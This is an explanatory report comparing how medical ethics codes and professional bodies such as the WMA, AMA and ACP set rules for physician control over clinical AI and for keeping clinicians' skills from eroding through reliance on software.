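# Human Control and the Maintenance of Clinical Skills in Medical Ethics Codes for AI

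## What is a medical ethics code, and what do its rules on AI cover?

A medical ethics code is a profession's written statement of what its members owe to patients, to one another and to the public. Most of the duties in these codes are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but since the late 2010s medical associations, regulators and specialty bodies have added rules for doctors who use AI in diagnosis and triage (sorting patients or images by urgency or risk). Two recurring principles are that a clinician keeps control of the decision and that clinicians keep the knowledge and skill to decide without the system.

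How far a rule binds a doctor depends on who wrote it. The 2006 article *On pandemics and the duty to care* describes professional codes as "soft law", a legal term for rules that guide conduct but are not legislation. On that reading, a code guides a doctor's ethical reasoning without replacing it, but a code that is too vague gives no guidance.

### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

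The body with the widest reach is the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations. Annoni (2025) writes in *Toward a Global Bioethics* that it was founded in 1947 and has over ten million doctors as members. Its International Code of Medical Ethics, which the WMA (2022) last revised in Berlin, has forty numbered paragraphs, most of which contain the word "must". The WMA has little power to enforce the Code because it doesn't license doctors or run a tribunal. Under paragraph 37, a doctor who sees a colleague breach the Code should be ready to report it to "the appropriate authorities", which in practice are bodies other than the WMA. Annoni acknowledges that the revision took four years of consultation and passed unanimously, but argues that the Code lacks political legitimacy.

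National associations are closer to individual doctors, but their powers vary by country. In a resolution on their independence, the WMA (2011) describes them as acting as professional associations and "sometimes as a trade union or regulatory body". The American Medical Association (AMA) is a professional association. Its ethics council sends recommendations to a House of Delegates. If the delegates adopt them, the council issues an Opinion for the next edition of the AMA's Code of Medical Ethics, as the council's published reports show. The AMA can expel a member but cannot take away a licence, because in the United States that power belongs to the state medical boards.

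Licensing regulators impose the discipline that can end a doctor's career. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors, and a serious breach of its guidance, *Good Medical Practice*, can cost a doctor the right to practise. *Organizational Professionalism*, an article on medical councils and public trust, dates the first edition of that guidance to 1995. The article's main case is Iran, where legal power has not been enough. The Iranian Medical Council issued a conduct guide in 2018 and has a disciplinary prosecutor's office under a 2004 law, but many professionals do not know the guide exists, and the law lets doctors report a colleague only over a personal grievance. Colombia has put medical ethics into a statute. *With regard to the reform of the law of medical ethics*, which defends a proposed change to that statute, warns that doctors who follow a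 rule without believing in it fulfil only a "coercive duty", not an ethical one.

Specialty colleges and societies write for one kind of doctor, so they can go into much more detail. In 2024 five radiology bodies from North America, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement on developing, buying, introducing and monitoring AI tools. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) cites it. None of the five can remove a doctor from a medical register, but some colleges train and examine specialists, and those that set the syllabus can require trainees to learn what a statement only recommends to everyone else.

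Intergovernmental bodies are further removed from individual doctors. The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in 2021, chiefly for governments, developers and health services, and no doctor can be charged with breaching it. The profession also tries to influence the WHO. At the 158th session of the WHO's Executive Board, the World Medical Association (WMA) spoke on behalf of dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, and cited its own AI policy in the World Health Professions Alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement*.

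Government, industry and health care draw up the last kind of code jointly. The nearest American example is the National Academy of Medicine code, although the Academy is an independent adviser. Developers, insurers, health systems, patients and former heads of federal agencies all worked on how the code should apply to their own groups. The National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, helped pay for it alongside three private foundations, according to the Academy's *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (Korsen, 2025). The drafters reviewed the literature from 2018 to 2023 and guidance from specialty societies and governments, interviewed experts, and released a draft for comment in April 2024. Most respondents found the draft clear and relevant, but only about half thought it was sufficient to focus attention and action on the issues they expected.

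The final version has ten principles, each labelled with a single word such as "safe", "equitable" or "accountable", and six commitments, such as monitoring performance and improving the well-being of the workforce. The drafters based the design on the theory of complex adaptive systems, in which a few simple rules can change a whole system if everyone in it follows them. They do not expect anyone to adopt the code in full, but call it a "touchstone" against which an organisation can check its own rules. According to Korsen, it presents the views of individual contributors, with no formal consensus behind them. Certification against the six commitments is so far only a proposal. The National Academy of Medicine does identify ways for others to exert pressure: clinicians who influence purchasing could write disclosure terms into contracts, insurers could raise or cut payment, and federal agencies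 could require more information on product labels.

The National Academy of Medicine's code has no separate rule for either of the two recurring principles, human control and the maintenance of clinical skills. None of its ten principles or six commitments gives a clinician the final decision. The training it proposes under workforce well-being is for competence in using AI, not for keeping up the skills needed to work without it.

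### The older duties

The AI rules come from duties that doctors already had, including competence. Under the WMA Code, physicians must provide competent care, keep learning throughout their careers "to maintain and develop professional knowledge and skills", and consult or refer when a case is beyond their capacity. Paragraph 8 allows physicians to certify only what they have personally verified. This rule was presumably written for sick notes and death certificates, but it takes on a new meaning when a doctor signs a report that software drafted.

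The WMA's Declaration of Seoul (2018) defines clinical independence as physicians' freedom to use their professional judgement in treating patients "without undue or inappropriate influence by outside parties or individuals". The outside parties it lists are governments, administrators and insurers, mostly in connection with costs. It does not list software suppliers, but the WMA's 2025 statement on AI still invokes it. Professional rules, standards and the evidence base all limit this freedom, and the WMA accepts that peer review committees may restrict it further. The Declaration would therefore only partly support a doctor who overrode a well-tested system on a hunch. The WMA's Declaration of Madrid (2019) extends the idea to the profession as a whole, claiming for it a central role in regulating its own members.

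On one influential reading, the duty to put the patient first stands above both. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, treats a doctor's freedom to decide only as a means to the patient's good. Patients may choose against all reason because the life is theirs, but doctors may not. So if a technology served patients better than the doctor's discretion does, limiting that discretion would be justified. The essay concludes that doctors still need discretion, given the limits of the AI tools of the time. To exercise it, they need enough information about the system and its output, enough competence to use that output in a decision, and enough freedom at work to depart from it for good reason.

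The AMA's main rule on new technology applies these duties to the moment when a doctor takes up a new tool. The AMA's *Ethically Sound Innovation in Medical Practice* (2014) began as a report from the ethics council and became Opinion 1.2.11 of the Code. In the Opinion the AMA counts new technology for diagnosis, treatment and health care operations as innovation. Doctors who adopt it should rely on sound scientific evidence, consult colleagues early, and watch for motives other than benefit to patients or the public. The wording hardens from "should" to "must" when a doctor offers an innovative service to a particular patient. The doctor must then:

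- hold back until he or she has "appropriate knowledge and skills";
- tell the patient how the service differs from standard care, what the risks are, and how much experience the doctor personally has with it;
- stop any innovative therapy that is not helping;
- share results with peers, bad ones included.

Hospitals and the profession should require doctors who adopt an innovation to have relevant knowledge and skills, and should provide "meaningful professional oversight". The AMA explicitly applied the Opinion to AI in a commentary published soon after President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

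Opinion 1.2.11 fits AI imperfectly. Its duties towards individual patients assume a doctor who chooses a tool and offers it to a patient, but a hospital may switch on an alert for every bed at once. The Opinion also addresses skill at the time a tool is adopted. *AMA Code Says* (2017), a short commentary in the AMA's ethics journal, likewise presents skill and experience as things a physician draws on to innovate. Opinion 1.2.11 does not cover what happens to the older skill after the new tool has been in daily use for some years.

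### Four kinds of system

Clinical AI includes many kinds of system, including some that doctors have used for decades, such as the cardiovascular risk calculators that the National Academy of Medicine cites. Four kinds are enough to show what the rules have to cover.

A lesion marker, technically called computer-aided detection (CADe), is software that analyses live video during a colonoscopy. As the doctor steers a camera through the bowel, the software draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor then looks again and decides whether to remove the growth. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth.

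A mammography risk score is software's rating of how likely the breast X-rays from an examination are to show cancer. The software gives one score for the whole examination, and some products also mark the suspicious area. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every examination, so a programme can also use the score to decide how much human attention each woman's images receive.

A deterioration or sepsis alert is software that runs in the background of a hospital's records. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delay in treating it can kill.) The software recalculates each patient's risk from pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and other entries, and warns a nurse or doctor when the risk crosses a threshold. Busy staff may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

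A language model that proposes diagnoses is the least specialised of the four. A doctor types in the history, findings and test results, and the model returns a list of possible diagnoses in fluent prose, often with reasons. A page of plausible reasoning is harder to check than a box on a screen that marks one spot for a second look, and a doctor who has not thought about the case first has little to check it against.

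### Support, triage and autonomous decision

The same software can do different jobs, depending on how its output is used. The mammography score is decision support if a radiologist sees it while reading the images and may disregard it. It is triage if the programme uses it to decide whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images, or whose images are read first. The software then determines how much scrutiny each woman gets before anyone has a diagnosis. If a low score triggers a letter with a normal result and no person has looked at the images, the system has made an autonomous decision.

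A rule that a doctor must review the output fits decision support easily. It fits triage less well, because the output is a place in a queue and the doctor may never learn which cases the software moved down. A fully autonomous decision reaches the patient with little or no review. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* reports a broad consensus that AI in individual care should support human decisions and never replace them. A pilot of autonomous prescribing in Utah, mentioned by Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, has started to test that consensus.

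In this report, human control means the power of an identified person to understand, refuse, change or stop what a system does in a patient's care. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's suggestion, or on the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill through lack of use.

### From the 2019 statement to the 2025 statement

Medical associations' early AI policies used their own term, "augmented intelligence", for AI that supports human judgement and does not replace it. The AMA used the term in its first AI policy, in 2018. The WMA (2019) then used it in its Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care, which its General Assembly adopted in Tbilisi in October 2019. The statement remained the WMA's policy for six years. When the WMA revised its International Code in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, it added no paragraph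 on AI.

In January 2025 the WMA's working group on medical technology opened a series of webinars for members. The notice for the first, the WMA's *Introduction to AI in Medicine* (2025), still referred readers to the 2019 statement on augmented intelligence. Delegates from 54 national associations then met in Porto from 8 to 11 October and adopted 21 policies, according to the WMA's *The World Medical Association General Assembly 2025 in summary* (2025). One of these, the Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care (WMA, 2025), replaced the 2019 statement and sets out a rule called "physician-in-the-loop". The assembly rescinded the 2019 statement and moved it to the archive.

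The WMA's press release, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration* (2025), followed on 14 October. In it, Jack Resneck, chair of the WMA Council, said physicians "must stay in control of clinical decisions". National associations have since continued to add their own policies. Henry reports that delegates at the AMA's 2026 annual meeting addressed transparency and the role of evidence-based care in health AI.

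## What do the codes require on safety and human control?

Physician-in-the-loop, which the WMA adopted as policy in October 2025, is one of several attempts to define human control of AI in medicine. The bodies behind these rules agree that a person should be able to overrule the software. They differ on who can do so, for which outputs and when, and these details determine whether a rule can work on a busy ward.

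### The texts compared

The WMA's wording is the strictest. It says a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs before they affect clinical care and must keep final authority over them. A team treating a patient should consult all relevant licensed professionals, but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

The AMA built up its position in stages. In late 2024 it adopted a policy, which *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints beneath a proposal for stricter rules. Under the policy, any clinical decision that AI influences must include points at which a "qualified human" can intervene. The AMA defines that person as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should step in. The policy leaves a loophole by stating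 that there "generally should be" a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions" without listing the exceptions.

In June 2026, according to Henry, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) directed it to lobby for laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous AI systems to fit into a physician-led team and work at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA's press release *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* states that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. That is a stronger claim than the one Henry reports, since a physician can direct the use of a tool without seeing each of its results.

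The American College of Physicians (ACP), the largest medical specialty organisation in the United States, has published two position papers on AI. The first, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (2024), recommended that AI complement, not supplant, the decision making of "physicians and other clinicians", and that physicians be able to override a system's "defaults". The ACP announced the second on 31 August 2026 in a press release, *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). The second paper's wording on judgement is narrower. AI should respect and promote "physician-independent clinical judgment", according to the list of positions in RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026). The paper also holds that autonomous systems should be rare, make only low-risk and low-complexity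 decisions, and always allow a clinician to be brought in, according to the summary in epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

Ireland's Medical Council, which regulates the country's doctors, published a position statement less than two weeks after the WMA's assembly. According to its central clause, quoted in a legal summary on Mondaq, doctors' "final authority should be their own critical thinking, reasoning and judgement". *AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council* (2025), in The Irish Times, reports that doctors must also "have confidence in the standard of the tool".

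Spain's national code for doctors, the *Code of Medical Ethics and Deontology* of CGCOM (the general council of Spain's medical colleges), has two articles on AI and health data. In the English version, Article 85 requires doctors to demand "ethical and final control" of research with AI, based on transparency, traceability and reversibility. In patient care, Article 86.1 allows data from large databases or robotic systems to inform a decision, but the doctor must still use the methods that good practice requires.

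The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance is broader than any of these. It states that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, and it does not reserve that control for physicians.

Russia has an older code and an unfinished one. GxP News' *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024) lists limited autonomy of AI systems among the older code's basic principles, along with patient safety and confidentiality. The ministry has since drafted a joint code with the AI Alliance, a technology industry group, which hosts it on a page titled *Code of Ethics in the field of AI in medicine and healthcare*. The joint code covers AI systems from development to decommissioning. The AI Alliance presented the first edition at a conference in June 2026, and the partners promised a final text for August. On 21 September the page still carried only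 the first edition, which 30 organisations had signed.

| Issuer | Date | Force | Who must be in control | Over what | At which moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMA | October 2025 | Policy of a federation that cannot discipline doctors | A licensed physician | All AI outputs | Before they shape care |
| AMA, standing policy in Tyroch | Late 2024 | Guides the AMA's lobbying | A licensed physician who can do the task without AI | Decisions that AI influences, "with few exceptions" | At set points, earlier as possible harm rises |
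| AMA, new policy in Henry | June 2026 | Instructs the AMA to seek legislation | The treating physician | Autonomous and semiautonomous tools | When directing the tool's use |
| ACP, in Daneshvar and colleagues | June 2024 | Position paper that guides the ACP's lobbying | Physicians and other clinicians | Clinical decisions, including AI "defaults" | During the decision |
| ACP, in epocrates | August 2026 | Position paper on physicians' ethics | The physician, or a clinician on call for autonomous AI | Decisions that AI supports or makes | During the decision, or whenever someone calls the clinician in |
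| Irish Medical Council, in Mondaq | October 2025 | Regulator's position, for use with its conduct guide | The doctor | AI recommendations | When interpreting them |
| CGCOM | 2022 | National professional code | The doctor | Research with AI; use of health data in decisions | No set moment |
| World Health Organization | 2021 | Guidance, chiefly for governments and health services | Humans | Health systems and medical decisions | No set moment |
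| Russian health ministry, in GxP News | December 2024 | Ministry code | No one named in the published summary | AI systems, through limits on autonomy | No set moment |

Not everything in a regulator's guidance is binding. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia describes its guideline, *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024, revised April 2026), as a recommended course of action and leaves doctors "reasonable discretion".

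### Who reviews, and with what authority

The WMA requires the reviewer to have a medical licence. That rule alone would let a psychiatrist approve software's reading of a mammogram, although the older duty of competence would forbid it. The AMA closes this gap by requiring a physician who could do the task unaided, but this excludes some of the doctors who stand to gain the most from AI. Tyroch mentions that AI could help rural primary care doctors offer care closer to what cities provide. Under the AMA's definition, a rural doctor who relies on software to read an eye scan because the nearest ophthalmologist is hours away would not be a qualified human for that scan.

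None of these bodies specifies how much work a review requires. A radiologist who studies the images before opening the software's report has reviewed the output, but clicking "accept" after two seconds arguably counts as a review too. The Irish wording is the closest to a standard because it gives final authority to the doctor's reasoning rather than to a signature.

At the AMA's June debate, Avani Patel, a delegate from Mississippi, described a program that diagnosed diabetes after reporting an HbA1c of 11.2, a very high reading for this measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The number was actually the patient's haemoglobin, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a blog's copy of a MedPage Today report. A doctor who checked the laboratory sheet would probably have caught the mistake, but one who read only the diagnosis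 might have prescribed treatment for diabetes.

The WMA wants clinicians and patients to have ways to question, review or override a recommendation. How explainable a system must be depends on the clinical risk and the system's autonomy. Where lives are at stake and nobody can fully explain the output, the WMA requires additional safeguards but does not specify them.

Doctors' formal authority to override AI means little if they are penalised for doing so. The WMA opposes making AI use a condition of licensure or reimbursement, and it forbids hospitals to use data about clinicians to penalise them. It also wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations compare with final decisions, which would record who overrides the software and how often. Only the ban on penalising clinicians with such data would then protect a doctor who regularly disagrees with the software.

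Under the *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) from New Zealand's regulator, the Medical Council of New Zealand, doctors should note when AI has influenced a decision. If they do not follow a recommendation, and this has significant implications for the patient, they should also record why. This is sensible because it helps a colleague who takes over the case, but it also means that, in ordinary use, a tired doctor has slightly less to write if they follow the AI's advice.

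A preprint from May 2026, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), proposes a fuller account of what control requires. It has not been through peer review, and its method is philosophical. The argument starts from Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma's idea that medicine has an internal morality, with duties that follow from a doctor's promise to help a sick person. Someone who makes that promise takes on responsibility for knowing, for relating to the patient and for judging wisely in the particular case. AI cannot bear any of the three, so it may enter care only under "meaningful human control", which is more than technical oversight of outputs. The preprint sets out five requirements:

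- clinical judgement comes first;
- nobody forces automation on clinicians;
- people can trace and explain what the system did;
- patients know about its role;
- clinicians have authority over diagnostic tools.

The WMA statement has clauses close to most of the five requirements. For instance, its opposition to AI mandates resembles the ban on forced automation. The five requirements add a reason to treat the clauses as one package, since doctors cannot make proper use of a right to override without the necessary information. They do not establish that a doctor with authority and information will notice when the system is wrong, which is a question for experiments.

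### A triage queue and an alert that never fires

Physician-in-the-loop works well for software that marks lesions, because nothing happens to the patient until the doctor acts. It is harder to apply to triage, because the order of the queue affects care as soon as staff follow it. Suppose software sorts 200 chest scans by urgency overnight. To review the order before it has any effect, a physician would have to look at all 200 scans, which would make the queue unnecessary. If the physician instead starts at the top and works down, a patient whose scan the software wrongly placed at number 190 will have waited most of the day by the time the physician reaches it.

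Physicians could instead keep control of the sorting rule by approving the threshold, checking a sample of the low-ranked cases and stopping the system if it performed badly. This would give them real control, but they would not review every output before it affected care.

The AMA's standing policy on health insurers suggests a compromise. When an insurer's software recommends denying or limiting care, the policy requires a physician to review the case before the decision becomes final. The physician must be licensed in the relevant state and belong to the specialty that normally treats the condition. The policy does not require this review for approvals. A similar rule for triage would have physicians look first at the patients whom the software proposes to delay. That would work for a short list of delayed patients, but it would save little work in breast screening, where the great majority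 of scores are low.

The WMA's rule is even harder to apply when no alert fires. Suppose a patient with early sepsis scores just below the alert's threshold, so the nurse gets no warning and attends to another patient. Whether the rule applies depends on what counts as an output, which the WMA does not define. If only warnings count, there was nothing to review, even though the lack of a warning affected the patient's care. If every score counts, reviewing them all would be impractical. In a hypothetical hospital with 500 beds and a new score for each every 15 minutes, the software would produce 48,000 scores a day. At ten seconds per score, physicians would spend about 133 hours a day reviewing them.

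Tracking recommendations does not solve this either, because a silent system makes none. The hospital has to identify patients who turned out to have sepsis and check how the software scored them beforehand. No doctor can do that at the bedside, so the duty to monitor a system after deployment does more to detect silent errors than the duty to review.

### Tasks that AI may do alone

The WMA seems to have known that its rule could not cover everything. In the preamble to the same statement, it accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, "but always under human accountability". Accountability is weaker than review, since a hospital can be accountable for a result that nobody reviewed. But a few lines later, the definition of physician-in-the-loop requires review of all outputs in advance.

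The two passages can be read as consistent if software may perform a task independently but a person must check its output. For example, software might measure a tumour by itself, and a physician might then check the measurement before choosing a treatment. This reading would rule out a screening programme that sends a normal result when no person has read the images. But the WMA also ties explainability to the "degree of autonomy granted to the system", so it presumably expected some systems to have real autonomy. The WMA doesn't list the well-defined tasks or say who decides which tasks qualify. A hospital could cite the statement to support either requiring human review or sending results without it.

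The Utah pilot that Tyroch describes lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions independently. Renewal is about as well defined as a clinical task can be, because the drug, the dose and the patient are already known. But LaTasha Seliby Perkins, who spoke for the American Academy of Family Physicians in the June debate, objected that refills of drugs such as anticoagulants "are not merely administrative transactions". A patient on a blood thinner who has begun to bleed needs someone to stop the drug, and an automatic renewal could do serious harm. So the WMA's criterion of a well-defined task is the wrong one here. The ACP's 2026 test is whether the decision is low in risk and complexity, which would separate a renewal of skin cream from a renewal of a blood thinner. The ACP also requires that a clinician always be available as a fallback.

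Delegates at the AMA meeting disagreed about how fast to act. Seliby Perkins wanted more study before any resolution, while Patel wanted a clear policy immediately. Tyroch's proposal went further than the policy that passed. It included model legislation to stop state medical boards from licensing AI "providers", but the delegates voted only to study licensing.

A Russian national standard that took effect in March 2026 distinguishes autonomous systems from partly autonomous ones, which a doctor must be able to correct, and from "second opinion" systems, which only advise, according to Mail.ru's *ГОСТ для систем искусственного интеллекта в медицине впервые разработали в РФ*. The classification names different levels of autonomy but does not settle which tasks are safe to automate. The WMA statement refers to degrees of autonomy without defining any.

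### The "augmented intelligence" framing

The associations' preferred term, augmented intelligence, is also relevant to human control. The AMA explained its choice in a report to its board, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. Daneshvar and colleagues consider the term more appropriate wherever AI informs clinical decisions, because they believe words affect trust. For the same reason, they advise against describing software with verbs such as "think" and "learn", since this might lead people to rely on it too much.

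The WMA also favours "augmented intelligence" because the term allows "more effective advocacy" with policymakers. The term's weakness is that it describes how people intend to use a system, not what the system does. The same mammography score can augment a radiologist or replace one, depending on how the screening programme uses it. The AMA ran into this problem in June 2026, when delegates called for a study of "autonomous and semiautonomous augmented and/or artificial intelligence". If augmented intelligence supports human judgement by definition, an autonomous version of it is a contradiction. The term therefore doesn't establish who is in control, which depends on how a clinic uses the software.

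### The safety duties around control

A doctor's review is only one safeguard, and the codes surround it with duties that apply before and after the doctor sees an output.

The WMA requires real-world validation before widespread adoption, with evidence of consistent performance, clinical efficacy and usability. It also requires an assessment of ethics and health equity for the particular setting and population. Daneshvar and colleagues ask for more on local performance, including tests with real users and real patients in different clinical contexts. They recommend pragmatic randomised trials, which test a tool under ordinary working conditions. As a cautionary example, they cite Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained on a small number of invented patient cases and which then recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments.

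The codes differ on who should ensure that AI tools are safe. In Ireland the doctor must have confidence in the tool, and the Medical Council of New Zealand expects doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. A single doctor cannot validate a sepsis model, so in practice this must mean relying on the hospital's checks. The AMA's standing policy puts part of the duty on institutions, which should not use systems whose risks they cannot mitigate. It also calls for developers to disclose how a product performed at similar hospitals. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP's 2026 paper supports local governance throughout a project's life cycle, with duties scaled to clinical risk.

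Daneshvar and colleagues write that most physicians have no clear understanding of where AI already operates in their own health systems. Even a careful doctor may therefore not know that there is anything to check, and no one can override a default without knowing that software set it. Daneshvar and colleagues call for clear information about where AI enters the workflow, which doctors need in order to exercise control.

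Monitoring has to continue after installation, because a system that passed its tests can get worse. The WMA says performance can decline because of new kinds of patients, changes in clinical practice, and drift even within the same population. Daneshvar and colleagues add that developers may retrain a model on records that the model itself has influenced. For example, if an alert prompts early treatment and the patients recover, the new records show warning signs followed by a good outcome, and a model trained on them may come to rate those signs as low risk.

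The AMA's most specific audit schedule is for insurers' claims-review tools. These would need a new audit after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines, and a full audit at least once a year. The same schedule would be reasonable for sepsis alerts.

For errors that do reach patients, the WMA says physicians "must be empowered" to report incidents, and the ACP asks for reporting mechanisms under a national strategy. American data on such incidents are still limited. Lyell and colleagues, whom the ACP's 2024 paper cites, found 266 reports involving 25 machine-learning devices in a Food and Drug Administration database. Most (238) concerned malfunctions, 25 concerned injuries and one concerned a death. An anonymous source blamed the death on insulin-dosing software that lowered blood sugar too aggressively, but the manufacturer could not confirm the report.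 Only 14 of the 266 reports were voluntary. Clinicians therefore seem to report few problems on their own initiative, and when a doctor catches an error and moves on to the next patient, the database probably contains no record of it.

Patients also have a form of control under the WMA statement, which says they should keep the right, "where feasible", to refuse AI and request a human-only assessment. "Where feasible" is a large qualification. Daneshvar and colleagues think that patients can reasonably opt out of a device such as an AI-guided insulin pump, but much less easily out of AI built into the hospital's records, which their own doctors may not know about. When refusal is impossible, the WMA requires that the patient's data remain anonymous and untraceable. This is an odd substitute for the human judgement the patient asked for, because it protects privacy instead. It also cannot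 work for a sepsis alert, because staff need to know whose score has risen.

The AMA offers a more modest right that hospitals could grant more often. The AI is still used, but patients may ask a licensed clinician for an additional review. Both rights depend on having someone who can still do the assessment without the software, and patients can use neither unless they know AI is involved. In a December 2019 survey that Daneshvar and colleagues cite, 95.7% of 926 respondents considered it important to be told when AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 86.5% wanted to know even about a small role.

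### Whose interests does a physician-only rule serve?

A rule that only physicians may approve what AI produces also protects physicians' work and standing. Critics can point to examples from the associations themselves. The WMA values its terminology partly for lobbying. In the June debate, Leanna Knight, a delegate for resident doctors, opposed replacing physicians with AI and added that "we have all made huge sacrifices to become a physician". Patient Care Online's *ACP Calls for End to “Provider” Terminology in Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the ACP has objected to the routine use of "provider" for physicians, arguing that the term undermines medical ethics and professional identity.

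A rule can be right whatever the motives behind it, and there are good reasons to have one identifiable person in charge. If a nurse, a pharmacist and two doctors all see the same warning, each may assume that someone else is dealing with it. Knight also raised a concern about fairness, fearing that health systems would deploy AI mostly in underserved communities, where vulnerable patients would get "algorithmic care" instead of a physician's evaluation.

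The effect on other clinicians is harder to defend. Nurses are often the first to see a deterioration alert, and they respond by repeating the measurements, calling for help or starting a protocol. Read literally, physician-in-the-loop would make them wait for a physician to review the alert first, and in sepsis that delay could be fatal. The WMA's answer is the clause on teams, but being consulted does not let a nurse make the decision, and the clause does not cover a clinic that has no physician. The WMA also wants AI to reach low-resource settings, where a nurse or clinical officer sometimes runs the clinic alone.

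The World Medical Association (WMA) has itself endorsed broader wording. At the 79th World Health Assembly in 2026, it issued a joint statement with the organisations that represent nurses, pharmacists, dentists and physiotherapists, which said that "licensed health professionals" should keep final clinical authority. The ACP's 2024 paper likewise refers to "physicians and other clinicians". The American Medical Association (AMA) has not been consistent. Its standing policy defines a qualified human as a physician, but its press release on explainable tools, *AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools*, refers to "physicians, and other qualified humans".

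The most useful part of these definitions for patient safety is the AMA's requirement that the person in control be able to do the task without the AI. For a given task, some nurses and radiographers would meet this requirement when many physicians would not.

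## What do the codes require on keeping clinical skills?

A doctor who can't tell when software is wrong gains little from the right to overrule it. The WMA addresses this problem in its 2025 statement, in a clause headed "Maintenance of competencies". Other bodies say less about it, and some ask only that doctors learn about AI.

### The World Medical Association's clause

Under the clause, physicians "must maintain core clinical expertise" while training to work responsibly with AI. Delegating tasks to AI must not erode the human capability needed for safety-critical care, or for continuity when AI systems are "unavailable or unreliable". Healthcare organisations should help with continuing education, simulation refreshers, periodic skills maintenance and failover procedures (written plans for working without the system). The WMA wants clinicians to be able to critically appraise an AI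 output, override it and, when necessary, perform essential tasks on their own.

The International Code already required doctors to keep up their knowledge and skills. But a doctor could arguably meet that duty while using AI all day, as long as patients did well. The new clause concerns how well a clinician does the task without AI.

Dealing with an "unreliable" system requires more than dealing with an "unavailable" one. An outage is obvious, but an unreliable system still produces results, so someone first has to realise that they are wrong. That takes some of the same skill that the clause is meant to protect.

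The WMA says physicians "must" keep their expertise but organisations only "should" support them, even though the hospital controls the rota, the simulator and often whether the software can be turned off. A radiologist whose screen always opens with the software's marks on the image can't practise reading without them unless her department arranges it. The WMA also doesn't specify how often anyone should practise or how good they have to be, and it doesn't define "core clinical expertise" or "essential tasks".

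The same statement gives firmer backing to AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI tools properly and assess them critically. Medical schools must include it in the curriculum, and mandatory professional development should reinforce it. In its closing recommendations, the WMA also asks medical associations to promote literacy programmes and educational institutions to teach AI. None of those recommendations repeats the duty to keep clinical skills, so a dean who read only these would add a course on AI but see no reason to protect time for unaided practice.

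### The American College of Physicians in 2024 and 2026

The ACP's 2024 recommendation on education was about preparing physicians for "AI-enabled health care systems". The duty to keep older skills appears only in the explanation underneath, where Daneshvar and colleagues write that training should leave physicians able to make decisions independently, both in case AI support becomes unavailable and, "more importantly", so that they can watch for its errors. The ACP's announcement of the paper, carried by Medical Xpress (2024), gave only the first reason. A hospital manager who relied on the announcement could reasonably conclude that a good backup server would be enough to address the concern.

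The main reason the 2026 ACP paper gives for maintaining clinical skills is that physicians need them to catch errors. According to epocrates' synopsis, deskilling is an ethical issue as well as an educational one because patients are harmed when an automated system errs and the physician can no longer catch the mistake. The paper discusses this risk under "competence", one of its three guideposts. According to Psychiatric Times, it warns that overreliance on AI could erode diagnostic and clinical skills, particularly among trainees and less experienced physicians.

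Calling deskilling an ethical matter makes each physician responsible for it, not only the people who run courses, and epocrates describes it as a risk that physicians "own". The drawback, as with the WMA's "must", is that a doctor may have to answer for a loss of skill that her workplace caused.

The formal positions of the American College of Physicians (ACP) are vaguer than this discussion. According to the list that RheumNow reprints, physicians and trainees must "recommit to the competencies of caring" and develop new competencies for using AI. "Competencies of caring" could include examining an abdomen or mean little more than a good bedside manner. The word "deskilling" does not appear in any of the four positions or in the ACP's press release.

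### When the remedy is AI literacy

The British Society of Echocardiography is a professional body for people who scan the heart with ultrasound, many of whom are not doctors. The position statement it commissioned, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), identifies deskilling as a risk to the workforce. It also describes "operator's dropout", in which people who no longer have to actively control or supervise the software come to rely on it too much and make more errors than those who intervene consistently.

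Bennett and colleagues' main remedy is a grounding in data literacy, the interpretation of AI models and quality assurance. These subjects are useful, but they don't teach echocardiography, so an operator could take every course and still get worse at measuring a heart chamber by hand. Bennett and colleagues also call for continuing professional development and for professionals to keep the final decision, but they do not require operators to practise without the software.

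The members of heart-patient groups in Staffordshire and Leeds whom the society consulted were more direct. They wanted staff to keep the same level of training, knowledge and competency for when the AI is inaccurate or unavailable. This is close to the WMA's clause, but the society reports it as a concern and doesn't make it a standard.

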